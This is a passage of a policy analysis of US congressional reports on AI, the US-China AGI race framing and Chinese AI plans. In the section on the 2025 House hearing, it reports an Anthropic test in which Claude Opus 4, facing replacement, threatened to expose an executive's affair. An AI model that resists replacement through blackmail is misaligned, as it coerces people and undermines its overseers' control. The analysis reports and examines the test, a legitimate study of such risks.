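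The factory loop is also more a prediction than an observed result. Luong was appropriately cautious in writing that industrial data "may compound into advantages." Records of welds should improve welding robots, but it is much less clear that they help a model reason, write software or do research, which are the abilities that would matter most for AGI.

### What Chinese officials mean by general AI

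In a list of key terms, Luong restated the 2024 definition of AGI, using the word "surpass." She also defined the Chinese government's term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as "general artificial intelligence" or "artificial general intelligence." In a footnote, she explained that Chinese documents use the term for AI with broad abilities, without equating those abilities with human intelligence. Officials connect it with practical goals such as making factories more productive.

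This weakens one kind of evidence for a race. When "AGI" appears in a translated Chinese plan, Americans can't assume it means a machine that outperforms the best human minds. It may mean a model that works in many industries. Some people in China may still want the more ambitious machine, and Luong left open whether the government emphasizes cheap, widespread AI because it prefers it or because it is short of chips. If the reason is the shortage, Chinese priorities could change once the shortage ends.

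The 2024 recommendation and the 2026 paper therefore rest on different ideas of what winning would require. If AGI could rapidly improve itself and do most of the world's research, the first country to build it might not need the best welding data. If AGI is instead a product that rivals can match within months, reaching it first would be worth little, and the country with the most users and factories would have the advantage. Luong's evidence on how quickly Chinese laboratories caught up in 2025 favors the second view for the models that existed then, but it can't show what would happen with a system that improves itself.

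### From AGI to data

In August 2026 the commission published another report, on how China collects and trades data. Guancha (2026), a nationalist Chinese news site, relayed Reuters' account of it with obvious hostility, but the substance closely matches Luong's paper. The commission reported that American AI companies had used up most of the open internet as training material, while China was systematically gathering business and machine data that can't be scraped from the web. Chinese companies had begun listing private datasets for sale on exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing.

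Kuiken said in an interview that the commission wanted Congress to create a national data strategy, and he called this its most important recommendation. He was the commissioner who had put the AGI program "on the table" two years earlier, so his choice is good evidence that the commission's priorities had shifted. He might still favor both, but a data strategy is meant to supply many companies with data over many years, and it doesn't depend on anyone building a particular machine first.

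The same article helps explain why Chinese technology companies had declined to meet Kuiken's delegation in July. In it, Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, says that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral investigator. Its reports had called for closer scrutiny of Chinese AI and scientific cooperation, so a Chinese executive who spoke frankly with its members would take risks for little benefit. If this explanation is right, the refusals are poor evidence that the companies were hiding a breakthrough.

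### The 2026 recommendations on AI

The commission published its 2026 report on November 18. Two of its ten chapters are about the ingredients of AI. Chapter 7 is called "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize: How China Is Turning Data into Assets and Ammunition." Chapter 8, "Silicon to Sovereignty," is about China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to trained models. The commission labeled Chapter 8 "Part One," which implies that it plans a second part.

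Radio Free Asia summarized three groups of proposals on AI.

The commissioners were concerned that Americans who use Chinese open-weight models might expose their data or give hackers a way in. They wanted independent security assessments and time-limited permits for certain uses, including critical infrastructure, national security and sensitive personal data. Companies would also have to disclose more about where a model came from.

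To sell advanced AI chips to China, a company would have to certify that the sale will not take manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The certification would cover advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins them into a working chip.

A "US Data Initiative" would coordinate how federal agencies manage data and give people a way to opt in to the use of their personal information. Data brokers could not sell or share that information without consent. They could not transfer sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary, even with consent.

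The chip proposal has the same purpose as the DX rating of 2024, which was to put American needs first when chips are scarce, but its method is gentler. Under a DX rating, the government's orders would have been filled first. With a certificate, the seller only promises that nobody in the United States is losing out. The world's chip factories were already struggling to meet demand, so almost any chip sold to China uses capacity that some American buyer would like to have. The rule would therefore amount to a ban on sales if officials read it strictly, or a formality if they read it loosely.

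The commissioners' findings suggest that China was far from winning the race. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, they found that Huawei and Cambricon still trailed Nvidia and faced bottlenecks in logic chips, memory, manufacturing equipment and software. The gap in computing power remained large, mainly because of American export controls. The commissioners also found that the Chinese military was actively seeking Nvidia's best chips. That is good evidence of military interest in AI, but an army can want fast chips for targeting, logistics or cyberattacks without planning to build AGI.

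The commissioners also described Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips remotely from data centers in Malaysia and other countries, without the licenses and identity checks the commissioners had wanted the year before. After criticism from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and members of Congress, the Commerce Department responded with a rule meant to block the practice.

None of these accounts mentions AGI, and neither does Bill Gertz's article *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*. News summaries leave out most of a 705-page report, so this is only weak evidence that the commissioners have abandoned the idea. It does suggest that the AGI proposal, which was first on their list in 2024 and made most of the headlines that year, was no longer the one they most wanted people to notice.

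The risks in these accounts all come from China and include hacking, data theft, military uses and what the commissioners called "AI-enhanced influence campaigns" aimed at Americans. The proposed security assessments are an advance on 2024, because the commissioners now want somebody independent to examine Chinese AI models before people rely on them. The most capable models are American, though, and a model's nationality has no bearing on whether its developers can control it. An assessment that looks for leaks and hidden access for hackers would also not be designed to test whether a system resists correction.

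### What the government did with the 2024 proposal

Congress has not created the AGI program. The DX rating was the only part of the request that did not need a vote in Congress, but it must be assigned to an approved program, and the commissioners had left the design of that program to others.

Two government actions in late 2025 resembled the proposal closely enough that they could be mistaken for its result. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The order described a race for dominance in AI and directed the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' computers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models on the data, and use the models to speed up research.

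The Genesis Mission resembles the commission's proposal mostly in being compared to the Manhattan Project. The commissioners had not named a lead agency, but the Department of Energy leads the mission. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The mission's purpose is to use AI for scientific discovery, and the order does not set AGI as a goal. An executive order also can't provide the new money that the commissioners wanted from Congress.

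The second was a section of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. It directed the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study where AI is heading, including the technologies that could lead to AGI, and what adversaries are doing to reach AGI. It must also plan how the military would adopt and govern such systems, including how people would still be able to override them. Its report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027.

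The committee is much closer to SCSP's 2024 task force than to the commission's crash program. It will study AGI and plan for it, but has no mandate to build it. It will also consider human control, which the commissioners left out. Its members are busy senior officials who may not do this work well, but Congress at least assigned it before the military has AGI.

Neither the order nor the law credits the commission, but it may still have influenced them, since presidents and legislators seldom name the advisers whose ideas they use. The ideas may also have come from elsewhere. The Manhattan Project comparison was circulating in Washington years before 2024, and SCSP and several companies were promoting similar ideas at the same time as the commission. The commissioners also sometimes endorse what legislators are already considering. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location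 tracking for exported AI chips in May 2025, six months before the commissioners recommended tracking.

The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jon Husted and Democrat Mark Warner, would require a report on China's AI power, the kind of evidence the AGI recommendation lacked. Such a report would have been useful in 2024, before the commissioners asked for a program justified mainly by what China might be doing.

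The politics of AGI have since changed. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's forecast, cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. It also reports emerging bipartisan support for ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. The commission's 2024 definition of AGI amounted to superintelligence, so some legislators are considering a ban on the technology that the commissioners asked Congress to fund.

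The commission's proposals on chips have better prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a push in both parties to tighten export controls in the year-end defense bill. It gives the immediate cause as a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom American intelligence officials suspected of working for China. If Congress passes new controls, the commissioners may be able to point to a matching recommendation, but the scandal will have influenced more votes.

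### Talks with China about AI

Two months before the 2026 report, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about the risks of advanced AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced the agreement on September 25, after Xi's meeting with Trump. The agreement consisted of a channel for contact about AI incidents and a series of talks that the Americans called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." The Chinese statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." The governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

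The American name identifies a particular technology as the danger, while the Chinese name could cover anything from superintelligence to chip exports. Governments that want different things from a meeting often describe it differently, and each can later say that the other has strayed from the agreed subject.

In passages of the 2026 report quoted by Gertz, the commissioners wrote that Chinese leaders had kept up "destabilizing activities", including cyber operations against American infrastructure and attempts to recruit American officials, while managing relations with Washington. They judged that the summits had not reduced Chinese efforts to weaken the United States. This judgment was about summits in general, and the commissioners may have had little time to consider the AI talks in particular. They finished gathering material for the 2025 report on October 10, and a similar cutoff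 in 2026 would have left them about two weeks.

The liberal Center for American Progress was also unimpressed. Its *Trump-Xi Summit Scorecard* (2026) concluded that Trump had traded long-term leverage for temporary truces and had won nothing meaningful on AI.

But the commissioners' evidence is a weak argument against an incident channel. Countries set up such channels because they expect to remain rivals. The Soviet Union kept spying on the United States after the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, but the agreement was still useful because it gave captains rules for avoiding collisions. If an American or Chinese AI system escaped its developers' control and began attacking computers in the other country, officials there would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an act of war. Continued Chinese hacking makes that harder to judge, which is a reason to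 want the channel.

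## Three other congressional bodies compared

While the US-China Commission was making its case, three other congressional bodies also advised Congress on AI: a House committee on China, a House task force on AI, and a national commission on biotechnology. All three published their main reports between December 2024 and April 2026. They wanted America to stay ahead, but disagreed about what that required and how much it had to do with China.

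### The Select Committee and DeepSeek

In 2023, the House set up the Select Committee on the Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's members are sitting representatives. It can investigate and hold hearings but cannot send bills to the House floor, so its members introduce bills under their own names.

The House Select Committee on the CCP's first major work on AI was a bipartisan report on DeepSeek, which had released its R1 model in January 2025. In its April 16 press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee called the company a serious national security threat. It accused DeepSeek of passing Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party and slanting its answers to match party propaganda. The committee also thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had built its model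 partly by distilling American ones.

According to the Taipei Times (2025), the committee found that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85 percent of its responses to suit the party. The examples concern democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights, so the figure presumably applies only to questions on such subjects. It is good evidence of censorship, which Chinese law requires, but is irrelevant to whether China is close to AGI.

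The committee made two policy recommendations. One was to expand export controls and enforce them better. The other, quoted in PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*, was to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise related to advanced AI." A sudden Chinese advance toward AGI would be such a surprise, and so would an American system that escaped its developers' control. The committee was unlikely to look for domestic surprises because it investigates China.

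### Two races with different endings

Ten weeks later the committee held a hearing that went much further. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), opens with the Republican chair, John Moolenaar, describing "a new Cold War" with AI at its center. Moolenaar did not mention AGI, but the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, raised it after playing a clip from *The Matrix* in which people fight an army of machines, and defined it as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention."

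Krishnamoorthi then said that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI." Like Helberg in 2024, he cited no source. But unlike the US-China commissioners, he concluded that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until they know it is safe. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. No one yet has a reliable test for alignment with human values, so such a law would either block AGI or depend on a weak test. Even so, a leading member of the committee was proposing a legal condition on American developers at a hearing about beating China.

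The three witnesses disagreed about what kind of race it was. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, told the committee that there were two. One was a commercial race for economic and military advantage, which he wanted America to win through "deregulation and acceleration." The other was a race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they build.

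Beall (2025) was blunter in his written statement, which said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived." He suggested that the United States might need a treaty with China, provided each side could verify what the other was doing. When he spoke, he was more cautious, saying that the two countries should consider a narrow dialogue if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. Waiting until then is risky because governments usually need years to work out how to verify an agreement. He also proposed a classified government program, which was not in his written statement, to test AI models for loss of control and for use as weapons.

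Beall's distinction is useful, but the two races are hard to separate in practice because the same companies compete in both, with the same chips and often the same models. A policy that speeds up commercial AI also gives developers more money and computing power for superintelligence. To accelerate one race while holding back the other, a government would need a rule for when a commercial model has become dangerous. Beall came close to supplying one when he said that "the very clear red line in which the danger starts" is the point at which an AI system can build its own successors.

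In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" and said that developers also had to get safety right. He expected what he called powerful AI, comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter," to be possible by late 2026 or early 2027.

Clark separated misuse from accidents, which he defined as actions by an AI system that its creators did not intend. As an example, he described an experiment at his own company, Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4 played an assistant with access to emails at a fictional firm. The emails implied that the firm would soon replace the model and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark stressed that the experiment was extreme and that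 nobody had seen such behavior in the real world, but added that models from every major laboratory did similar things when tested.

Clark then said of this kind of risk that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China." The claim about China is easy to accept, since Anthropic has no say over Chinese laboratories. He offered less support for the claim about managing it at home. Managing a behavior requires finding it in a test, but finding it doesn't show that anyone knows how to remove it.

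His figures on misuse also show how incomplete US protections were. Anthropic asked several models 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1 refused four. Two Claude models did much better, refusing 13 and 12, but still answered about half.

The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank, worried mainly that the United States would move too slowly. He said the country could lose if it took "counsel of our fears," or if it carelessly let China take its inventions. He called China a fast follower, a country that copies and improves on what others invent. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, points out that if China follows whatever pace America sets, going faster also makes China go faster, and the gap between them may not grow.

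### How members answered the warnings

Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said that "safety and speed are conflicting values" and asked how far getting safety right might set the United States back in the race. Clark replied that so far he saw no tradeoff. He argued that people buy more cars because cars have airbags and seat belts, and that safe American AI would likewise sell better than Chinese AI.

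The comparison works for reliability, because customers notice when a chatbot makes things up and can switch to another. It works less well for loss of control. A buyer gets the full benefit of a seat belt, but an AI system that escapes could harm millions of people who never bought it, and buyers have little reason to pay to protect those people.

Clark soon gave a different answer when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk systems should have to pass an independent check. He said the question showed the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible." He thought it was too early for a requirement and that government and industry should first agree on the tests, ideally within a year. That may be sensible, since a law needs a workable test, but by his own forecast the tests would be ready only a few months before the systems they were meant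 for.

Mahnken answered Johnson's question more directly, saying that too much attention to safety could "absolutely" slow the United States down. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks, but gave no evidence. SCSP's memo to Trump's transition team had described one of Beijing's leading AI institutes as dedicated to safe and controllable AGI.

Some members turned warnings about control back into arguments about China. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, clearly understood that AI systems might soon do their own research in ways people can't control. He then asked what red line "we cannot allow the Chinese" to cross. Beall's answer, about a system that builds its own successors, applied to any country. Moran agreed that the line was critical and concluded that America had to win the race.

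Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the country should pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project," and that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. His position was close to the US-China Commission's in 2024, though he and the chair belonged to opposite parties. Clark told him that the analogy was partly wrong, because private companies had already built the most advanced AI, but he thought it was right about keeping energy and computing power in the United States.

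Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether any country, "including our own," could lose control of an AI system that the whole world would then have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

All three witnesses at the hearing wanted America to lead, and two also wanted the government to test for behavior that developers don't intend. The testimony Congress heard depended a good deal on whom the committee had invited. The US-China Commission's February 2024 hearing had no panel on AGI.

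### What the committee asked for in 2026

The House Select Committee on the CCP published its next report on AI, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, on April 16, 2026. The committee says on its page for the report that the investigation covered both legal and illegal ways China obtains chips and AI capabilities. Each of the report's eight findings comes with a recommendation, and several of the recommendations name a bill.

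The proposals would tighten controls at each step of making AI. The MATCH Act would have the United States first ask its allies to restrict chipmaking machines and then close the remaining gaps by itself. The SCALE Act would tie the number of chips China may import to what China can make itself, so that imports could not make up for a shortfall in its own production. The committee wanted prosecutors to consider charging distillation under espionage and computer fraud laws. It cited Anthropic's claim that three Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

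The House Select Committee on the CCP and the US-China Commission gave Congress opposite advice on remote access to chips. In 2025 the commission had wanted companies to rent out their most powerful exportable chips instead of selling them. The committee wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting controlled chips because, it wrote, those companies were already using data centers in Southeast Asia to train their best models. The committee's position fits the race framing better.

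The report cites court cases, shipment values and company disclosures, and is far better documented than the 2024 AGI recommendation. In one case, smugglers relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and declared them as "adapters." The word "steal" in the title covers more than theft. The committee explained that some of the conduct was plainly illegal and some exploited gaps in the law.

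None of the eight recommendations deals with loss of control, although witnesses had warned the same committee about it at length ten months earlier, in June 2025. The recommendations omit it partly because the investigation was about how China obtains technology.

The committee's main conclusion also weakens the case for hurrying. The committee wrote that without Western machines, chips, memory and models, "China could not field a competitive AI industry." If that is right, Washington can widen its lead by slowing China down and has less need to speed up. Beall had made a similar point at the 2025 hearing when he said that the two countries' relative speed is what matters. A wider lead gives American developers time, which they could use for testing or for building the next model sooner. The committee did not recommend how to use it.

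The witnesses at a hearing on the same day did not agree that there was a single race. Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, began with the race framing in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026): "We are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher."

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the same members that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI throughout the economy. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), he acknowledged that some Chinese companies do talk about AGI. He also thought distillation could not fully explain China's progress, because Chinese researchers publish real innovations that American researchers recognize.

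Chan supported export controls, but he also wanted the United States and China to consider common safety protocols and a channel for sharing information about suspicious use. He argued that a skilled attacker could split a task between American and Chinese models so that neither model's developer saw enough to stop it. All his examples were of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. Five months later, the two governments agreed to talk about AI.

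In June 2026 the committee turned to economic espionage. Legis1, a news service on Congress, reported that Khanna, by then the senior Democrat, pressed a witness about old posts that called for stripping Chinese Americans of their citizenship. The dispute also matters for AI, because a contest with China that drives foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers away would hurt the United States. Krishnamoorthi had told the 2025 hearing that such people make up 70 percent of America's AI researchers.

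### The House Task Force

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence published its report on December 17, 2024, four weeks after the US-China Commission asked for its AGI program. House leaders had launched it that February with 24 members, half from each party, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

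The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence produced a 273-page report. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) lists 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The task force's members wanted America to keep leading the world in "responsible AI innovation." A country can be ahead in AI and still miss that goal if its innovation isn't responsible.

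The report is organized mainly by domestic policy subject, with chapters on privacy, civil rights, education and work, copyright, energy, farming, health care and finance, and one on national security. No chapter is about AGI. The members treated AI as something many parts of government would have to deal with at once, as they do with electricity or the internet.

Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* lists the principles that connect the chapters, starting with identifying whether an issue is really new, then promoting innovation and protecting people against risks and harms. For example, it is already illegal for a bank to turn down loan applicants because of their race, so if a bank uses AI to do this, Congress may only need to make sure that regulators can detect it. But a convincing fake recording of somebody's voice may need a new law.

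The members therefore favored "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework," as quoted in Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. Each agency would regulate AI in the field it already knows, with health officials handling medical AI and financial regulators handling AI in lending. The members also thought it unreasonable to expect Congress to settle everything at once and preferred to move in steps.

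China appears mainly in the national security discussion, where the members noted that America's adversaries were adopting AI for military use. The members favored restraint as well as speed. The Washington Times reported that they wanted "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policies, with the House Armed Services Committee leading the hearings.

The members' two positions on catastrophic harm both concern misuse. They wanted the government to evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in light of what AI can do, and they found only limited evidence for restricting open models.

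The Task Force avoided the race framing, but its method is a poor fit for loss of control, which the race framing had also left unaddressed. Under a sectoral framework, no agency would clearly be responsible for a general-purpose system that resists correction, because such a system is neither a medical device nor a financial product. Moving in steps also assumes that Congress can watch a problem develop and correct its mistakes, which is usually possible in lending or farming but might not be with the first system that escapes control.

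### The biotechnology commission

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology resembles NSCAI most closely. Congress created it in a defense law for fiscal year 2022 to study a technology rather than a country. Its members include legislators and outside experts, and Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chairs it. Eric Schmidt and Khanna served on it.

*Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, the commission's April 2025 report, warned that China was moving quickly toward dominance in the field and that the United States had about three years to act. It called for at least $15 billion over five years and a new White House office to coordinate policy. The report framed biotechnology as a race and specified a funding amount, a deadline and an official in charge, all of which the US-China Commission had left out of its AGI proposal.

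An AI model can learn to predict how a protein folds or how a changed gene affects a cell only if researchers have recorded enough examples in a consistent form. The commissioners therefore wanted the government to treat biological data as a strategic resource. They proposed a single point of access to high-quality data, and common standards so that AI developers could use it.

Knowledge that helps a scientist design a medicine could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Clark's testimony suggests that a lead over China does not remove this problem. On Anthropic's tests of whether a model can help design and acquire a pandemic pathogen, DeepSeek's updated R1 scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. Safeguards were therefore needed more in America, which had the stronger model.

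The commissioners recommended safeguards as well as speed. They asked Congress to direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" biotechnology research, and to have the Pentagon define principles for the military's ethical use of biotechnology. The request on research is broad, and its value depends on the rules that follow. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known pathogens, but if the check is voluntary, a dangerous customer can find a company that doesn't do it.

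A commission can urge Congress to beat China and to take safety precautions in the same report. Biotechnology may have made this easier, because laboratories have had accidents, governments have built biological weapons, and officials already have safety rules to extend. AGI has no such record, so commissioners who want to include safety have fewer precedents to draw on.

### Mandate, members or date

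| | Select Committee | House Task Force | Biotechnology commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main proposals | Tighter controls on chips, chipmaking machines, cloud access and distillation | Regulation by existing agencies, in steps | At least $15 billion and a White House office |
| Evidence that China seeks AGI | Assertions by members, which a witness disputed in 2026 | Not a subject of the report | Not a subject; the evidence is about biotechnology |
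| Risks named | Censorship, spying and misuse in reports; loss of control at the 2025 hearing | Harms to consumers and workers, and misuse | Chinese dominance, and the safety and security of research |
| Recommendation on loss of control of AI | None in the 2026 report | None devoted to it | None devoted to it |

The dates of the reports and proposals explain little of the difference between them. The Task Force and the US-China Commission gave Congress very different advice, though they reported four weeks apart and had the same models and the same news about China available to them. The Select Committee covered loss of control most fully at the hearing in June 2025 and left it out of the 2026 proposals, even though AI had improved in the meantime.

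The bodies' mandates help explain how they treated AI and China. The two bodies that Congress or the House created to watch China described AI mostly as something China might take or win. The Task Force, which had to cover AI as a whole, gave China little attention. NSCAI and the biotechnology commission each had to study a technology and its security implications, and both combined competition with safeguards.

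Schmidt served on three bodies with different mandates, so membership alone can't explain why they treated safeguards differently. NSCAI and the biotechnology commission both asked for safeguards, while SCSP, which had no mandate from Congress, left testing out of its AGI memo.

Individual members and witnesses seem to decide whether a congressional body on China discusses AGI at all. A mandate to watch China doesn't necessarily lead a body to call for an AGI race. The US-China Commission had the same mandate in 2024 and 2025 but asked for an AGI program only in 2024, after Kuiken proposed it. AGI came up on the Select Committee because Krishnamoorthi raised it and the committee had invited Beall and Clark. Different witnesses in February 2024 might have raised questions for the US-China commissioners to answer before they voted.

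## What is known about China's pursuit of AGI

Jacob Helberg and Raja Krishnamoorthi both said, without citing a source, that China is racing for AGI. Kyle Chan disputed this claim before the House Select Committee. The dispute matters because, as ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* points out, the American story of a race assumes that China is also racing toward AGI.

In the claim that China is racing to build AGI, "China" can mean the government or the country's companies and research institutes. The government might want AGI when nobody in China can build it, or Chinese companies might get close to it while officials care mainly about factories. The aims of the state, the aims of companies and institutes, and how close Chinese models are to the best American ones therefore each need their own evidence.

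### Targets in the national plans

NSCAI and SCSP both relied on the AI plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council wanted China to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center." It set targets for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion at the 2017 exchange rate) by 2030.

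These targets are for the size of the AI industry. Officials who expected a machine that could do nearly all intellectual work by 2030 would have had little reason to measure success that way.

The planners called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted to "build China's first-mover advantage" in it. But the advantage they described spanned manufacturing, medicine, city management, farming and defense, which is much closer to NSCAI's idea of winning than to the US-China Commission's. They admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) points out that their plan mentions general AI once, in a line about research on mathematical models.

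In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued its "AI+" policy, directing officials to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation. The targets are a penetration rate for smart devices and AI agents above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The policy doesn't include a method for calculating that rate, but a shop that uses an AI agent to answer customers would presumably count toward it.

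Chan found no direct reference to AGI in the policy, but it calls for better basic theory, new model architectures, very large computing clusters and "multi-path technology exploration." All of these would be useful for building AGI, but also for narrower goals such as improving factory robots.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, includes a new phrase, "exploring pathways towards AGI development." *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a newsletter that reviewed all 30 mentions of AI in the document, calls the phrase the plan's most novel addition. It interprets the wording as deliberately cautious, since it implies neither a date nor confidence in any one method. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that the reference takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages.

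The research firm Trivium China called this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but the same Chinese term appears in the 2017 plan. More usefully, Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* notes that the planners demanded "decisive breakthroughs" in computer chips, machine tools and basic software and told the state to take "extraordinary measures", whereas they told it to explore AGI. In 2026, then, the planners ordered a crash effort for technologies that China has to buy abroad, but not for AGI. More chips would also help anyone in China who is trying to build AGI, but phones, cars and weapons need them too.

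### How officials use the term

The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, as Luong explained in her paper for the US-China Commission. Chan writes that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, used the term after a 2023 meeting led by Xi Jinping, and that an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* later contrasted it with AI that can do only specific tasks.

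That article supports Chan less than he suggests. Its author wrote that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can generalize as a person does, solving unfamiliar problems creatively by recalling what it has learned. Many Americans would accept this as a description of AGI. But the passage contains nothing about a system that outperforms the best human minds or improves itself, the features that make Americans fear coming second.

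Other officials have used the term more loosely. In March 2024 a national legislator asked for a national plan to develop AGI, according to *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (Ma, 2024). The article, in the state-run *China Daily*, describes AGI as AI versatile enough to write essays, check programs for bugs and make business plans, all of which ChatGPT could already do. The request suggests that China had no public plan of this kind at the time, though an ordinary legislator would probably not know about a secret one.

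### Official statements on safety

The public record contradicts Thomas Mahnken's suspicion that nobody in China was discussing the risks of AI. In 2017, Chinese planners already wanted AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said a July 2024 party document was the clearest sign yet that concern about AI safety had reached the top leadership.

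The five-year plan goes into more detail, calling for risks to be managed over the whole life of an AI system, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* traces this language to Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. At the same meetings in March 2026, the industry minister said that AI must "remain under the control of people." Qi Xiangdong, who chairs a cybersecurity company and sits on a national advisory body, warned that AI could escape human control. His business gave him a commercial reason to raise the alarm, but he was evidently able to do so in public.

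Such statements are also hard to translate into English because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm), as the translator of the AI+ policy notes. An official who promises *anquan* may mean protection from a model that resists its developers, from hackers, or from a chatbot that criticizes the party.

Chinese planners went further than the US-China commissioners did in 2024 by asking for a system to manage risk. But the only specific dangers listed in the five-year plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, and the planners did not say in it that the system should deal with loss of control. Concern about safety also does not rule out a race, because a government can order its companies to be careful and still hope that they reach AGI first.

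### The case that Beijing wants adoption

Some analysts, including Sheehan and Chan, think the Chinese government mainly wants to regulate AI and put it to practical use. Sheehan has written that Beijing is "leading the way" in AI regulation. Chinese companies must register algorithms and pass security assessments before offering many AI services to the public, and the new five-year plan would strengthen both requirements. A government that valued speed above all else would be more likely to drop them. However, rules on public services do little to slow a laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it for internal use.

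Chan gives three reasons for thinking that AGI is not an obsession in Beijing as it is in parts of Washington:

- Chinese technology leaders who talk about AGI rarely predict it within a year or two, and official documents give dates for adoption, not for a sudden jump in ability.
- They seldom assume that the first country to get there wins everything. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, said in January 2026 that once somebody has proved a technical path, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better.
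- Officials treat AI as they treated the internet, as a technology that every industry should use. Their "AI+" policy even borrows its form from an "Internet+" policy of 2015.

Yao's point deserves the most weight because if Chinese leaders believe they can catch up after an American breakthrough, they don't need a crash program, even if they want AGI very much. The third reason is more open to dispute. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, argues in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that for Beijing, AI is unlike any other general-purpose technology.

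Chan also suggested that outsiders look for signs of a secret race in what the government does with chips, computing power and open models. These signs make a good test, though none is conclusive.

Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its own chipmakers. A government trying to build AGI as fast as possible would import as many as it could get. The limits are Chan's best evidence that China is not doing this, because they leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power now. But a government pursuing AGI might make the same choice if it expected a long contest or an American embargo.

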